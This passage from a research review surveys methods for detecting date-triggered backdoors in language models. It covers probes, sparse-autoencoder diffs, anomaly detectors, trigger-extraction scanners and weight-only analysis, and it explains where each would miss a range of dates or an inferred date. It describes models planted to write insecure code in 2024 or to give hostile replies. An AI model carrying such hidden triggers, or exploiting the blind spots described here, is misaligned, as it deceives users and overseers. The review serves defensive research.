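To check whether the probe was detecting the year rather than the coming behaviour, the researchers also tested it on questions unrelated to programming, which the model answered normally in both years. The probe's scores for 2023 and 2024 overlapped on these questions. In the middle layers, the year strongly separated the activations for coding questions but hardly affected those for other questions. The probe used only the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it must have detected a sign of what the model was about to do.

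Probes are more promising than text searches when behaviour depends on a range of dates or an inferred date, because dates that lead to the same behaviour may produce similar activations just before the answer, whatever the wording of the prompt. Anthropic did not test ranges or inferred dates, so this remains a reasonable guess.

A probe also needs a prompt that would trigger the behaviour, so it cannot show in 2026 what a model will do in 2030 unless someone supplies prompts that seem to come from 2030. However, it can keep running while people use the model and raise an alarm when the date arrives. In date-varied testing, a probe removes the need to generate and check answers, though the tester still needs enough tasks to include some that the behaviour affects.

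Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when the prompts it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 leads to insecure code, and a probe catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm alone would therefore not justify blocking the model's answer, but it could trigger a slower check.

### Does a detector find the behaviour or the date?

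In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used a different method on a 360-million-parameter model with a similar condition. The model wrote database code with a security hole for 2024 and safe code for 2023. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

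Every prompt that the best feature flagged gave the year as 2024 (100% precision), but it flagged only a quarter of the 2024 prompts (25% recall). The threshold largely determined these figures. It marked the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, as active, and 500 prompts gave the year as 2024, so even a perfect feature could have flagged only a quarter of them.

Kumar acknowledges the effect of the threshold. A more serious limitation for an investigator is that choosing the best of 30,720 features required knowing which prompts contained the trigger. The test also had no 2024 prompts on which the model would behave normally, so unlike Anthropic's experiment, it can't show whether the feature detected the coming security hole or just the year. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning left a clear trace, but much weaker evidence that someone could find an unknown date this way.

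The closest published analogue to an inferred date is a condition based on the user's job. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested a model that gave a fixed hostile reply if a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The model had to infer the job from the text, much as it might infer the year from a news story.

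One detector makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer changes in each copy. It does the same for a set of trusted prompts. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, their probabilities should tend to rise and fall together. An answer whose probability does not move with those of the trusted answers probably came from an unusual mechanism.

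The detector reached an AUROC of 98.2% on the job condition, while four methods that looked for unusual activations reached between 45.4% and 76.1%. On a fixed phrase, the same four methods all exceeded 94% after the model had learned the behaviour well. A condition that a model infers can therefore be much harder for some detectors than a fixed phrase.

The 98.2% figure may not carry over to dates. The hostile reply was always the same, which makes it easier to distinguish than insecure code. In image models, the method also separated unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones, so it might flag a harmless prompt from 2035 because the trusted prompts all came from earlier years. An investigator could reduce this risk by including trusted prompts from many dates, but would first have to establish that the model behaves normally on them.

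### Recovering the trigger text

Probes and anomaly detectors judge one prompt at a time. Microsoft's scanner instead tries to extract the trigger from the model itself, using the fact that models often memorise parts of their training data. As Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, the scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. The model often reproduces pieces of its fine-tuning data.
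2. It groups similar outputs and looks for text that recurs in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of that text in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect. A likely trigger makes the model's output more predictable and different from its usual output, while the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger in the model's internal calculations.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

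For insecure code, "enough" meant that a candidate more than doubled the rate of security holes found by the code checker CodeQL. The table shows the best candidate for each of the six models triggered by "Current year: 2024".

| Model | Best candidate | Insecure code with the candidate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, run 1 | Code fragment containing "execute" | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini, run 2 | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | Yes |
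| Phi-4-mini, run 3 | "Current year: 2024." | 80% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 1 | "year: 2024" | 45% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 2 | Code fragment containing "import Flask" | 20% | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 3 | "Current year: 2024." | 90% | Yes |

The scanner flagged five of the six and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. This is the most direct evidence that an investigator can find a date without guessing it first. But the six come from only two original models, and each percentage in the table is based on 20 prompts.

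The scan also had the advantage of targeting insecure code from the start, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested these models on programming tasks and counted security holes. An investigator looking for repeated phrases would have used a different score and might have missed the behaviour. The researchers suggest that others could design scores for more kinds of behaviour.

In a separate test, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply to a fixed phrase, and none of 13 clean models. The trigger in those 41 models was not a date, so the scanner's 88% detection rate should not be combined with the results for 2024. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

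Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of hidden behaviour. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

The second step would probably miss a range of dates, because it keeps only short strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. If ten years each appeared in a tenth of the outputs, none would pass. The scanner might keep words that the outputs share, such as "Current year", but those words alone might not trigger anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often still worked, but they report that experiment only for the fixed phrase. They do not report what the six date-triggered models did when the prompt gave 2025.

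When a model infers the date, there is no fixed trigger text to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to extract memorised examples from a model whose trigger was a meaning rather than a phrase, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised any. The result comes from a single model, but it is consistent with the scanner's dependence on repeated text.

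### Searching by meaning

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't need the exact trigger. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compare the two models on other prompts. The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

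In one test, the suspect model responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition scored on average 204 standard deviations above harmless ones. Prompts that nearly met it scored 3.7 standard deviations above, enough to suggest where to look. For two other models, the near misses scored less than one standard deviation above harmless prompts.

This could help detect behaviour triggered by a range of dates, because a prompt dated 2031 might score highly even if the investigator never tried the exact starting date. The investigator would still need prompts from a wide range of years. Rare dates might also score highly for harmless reasons, so it would help to compare the scores with other models' scores on the same prompts.

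In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and searched for its trigger. They gave "the year is 2028" as an example of the kind of trigger they wanted to find, but did not test a date. Their most successful method searched for a change to the model's activations that would make it produce the behaviour on harmless prompts. The method built this change from sparse autoencoder features, whose labels might then reveal the trigger.

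The method found the conditions in three simple models. One refused any request related to fruit, and another responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The third gave a fixed response when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. One researcher designed this model, and another identified the condition knowing only the response.

All three responses hinted at the trigger. The fruit model's refusal, for example, mentioned a dislike of fruit. A simpler version of the method still found the fruit features when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", but that model is still an easy case.

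The methods failed in more realistic tests. One model warned people with peanut allergies about bananas, and the researchers tried to recover "peanut" from the warning. They found changes that produced the warning, but none of the main features related to peanuts. They also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons and tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". The simpler method placed a Mars feature among its top ten in only one of three layers, alongside features for unrelated concepts such as clothing and punishment.

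To find a range of dates this way, an investigator would need a feature for something like "after 2027", and to find a date that the model infers, they would need one that responds to clues as well as numbers. Models may have such features, but Qin and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that current methods would identify them reliably. The investigator would also need to know the behaviour already, and often nobody does.

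### Reading the weights alone

An investigator may not want to run a suspect model that can use tools or take actions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that never runs the model. The investigator needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it came from, and several clean fine-tuned versions of that base model.

The method subtracts a clean version's weights from the suspect's, which gives the difference ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, it uses the base model to find the activations x(k) that the token normally produces at a given layer. It then calculates

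σ(k) = the average size of ΔW · x(k),

taken over the weights that process those activations. A large value means that fine-tuning has changed how the model reads that token.

These values are almost useless by themselves, because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others whatever the training data. The values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares pairs of clean models in the same way to find each token's usual average, μ(k), and standard deviation, s(k), and ranks the tokens by

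z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

In all 14 ordinary tests, the highest-ranked word or word fragment belonged to the trigger. For the phrase "Quartz ledger", for example, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the rules before running these tests, which makes the result more convincing. However, the 14 models used only six trigger phrases, and no model had more than about 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion.

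The method could not report a year because it considers only tokens of at least three letters, which excludes every number. For "Current year: 2024" it might return "Current" or "year". But if harmless training examples contained "Current year: 2023", those words would not distinguish the two conditions, because only the final digit differs.

Removing the filter would let numbers through, along with the punctuation and fragments that Khilar added it to exclude. A range of dates would also be a problem, because the method scores one token at a time and "after 2027" is a relation between numbers. A model that infers the date might rely on many weak clues, with no single token that stands out.

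*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested related methods on a larger model with 4 billion parameters. Two of the conditions were topics rather than phrases. For example, any question about classical music made one model bring up whales. The best method converts the weight changes into lists of words that describe the behaviour. It put a relevant word among the first ten in 11 of 12 tests.

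An investigator could use that to decide what to look for before varying the date. It would be less useful for insecure code, which has no single characteristic word. The lists also leave out digits, so they could not show a year.

As a control, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. This control should be standard in such work. A method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it as highly in this harmless model as in the one with the hidden behaviour. The method could therefore show that a model had learned to recognise the trigger, but not that the trigger changed its behaviour.

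This matters especially for dates, because a model can be sensitive to them for many legitimate reasons. If a weight-based method flagged "2030", the investigator would still have to run the model with 2030 in the prompt and compare its answers with those for other years.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers test detectors on models with planted behaviour because they know the trigger and can check whether a detector found it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe these models as stand-ins for models that develop abnormal behaviour naturally, which researchers can't yet obtain reliably. The stand-ins may be easier to detect than the natural cases, for reasons that differ by method.

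Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised examples that contain the trigger, and there might be no such examples for a date dependence learned from millions of ordinary documents. Khilar's method compares a model before and after fine-tuning, so it would not find a dependence the base model already had. Anthropic suspected that the strong signal in its experiment might have come from how the researchers created the behaviour, and left open whether a probe would work on a model that became deceptive by itself.

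Haselhorst and colleagues also tried their method on behaviour they had not planted, the censorship of sensitive political topics in Qwen2.5. Of the 518 groups of prompts in their test, two were relevant. The method scored 0.54 with one measure of the difference in activations and 0.30 with another, where 1 means that the relevant groups came first and a random order scores 0.16. It therefore detected some of the behaviour, but less clearly than in most of the planted cases. The developer may also have intended the censorship, so it is only a partial substitute for behaviour that nobody intended.

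Of the detection methods, date-varied testing makes the fewest assumptions about how the behaviour arose. It works even if the model has not memorised a trigger and no clean version of the model is available. It has already found an unplanned case, in which Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer when the prompt set the date in the year 3846. None of the detection studies described here used that case, but it would make a useful test because the model is public, the effect is large and researchers know a date that causes it.
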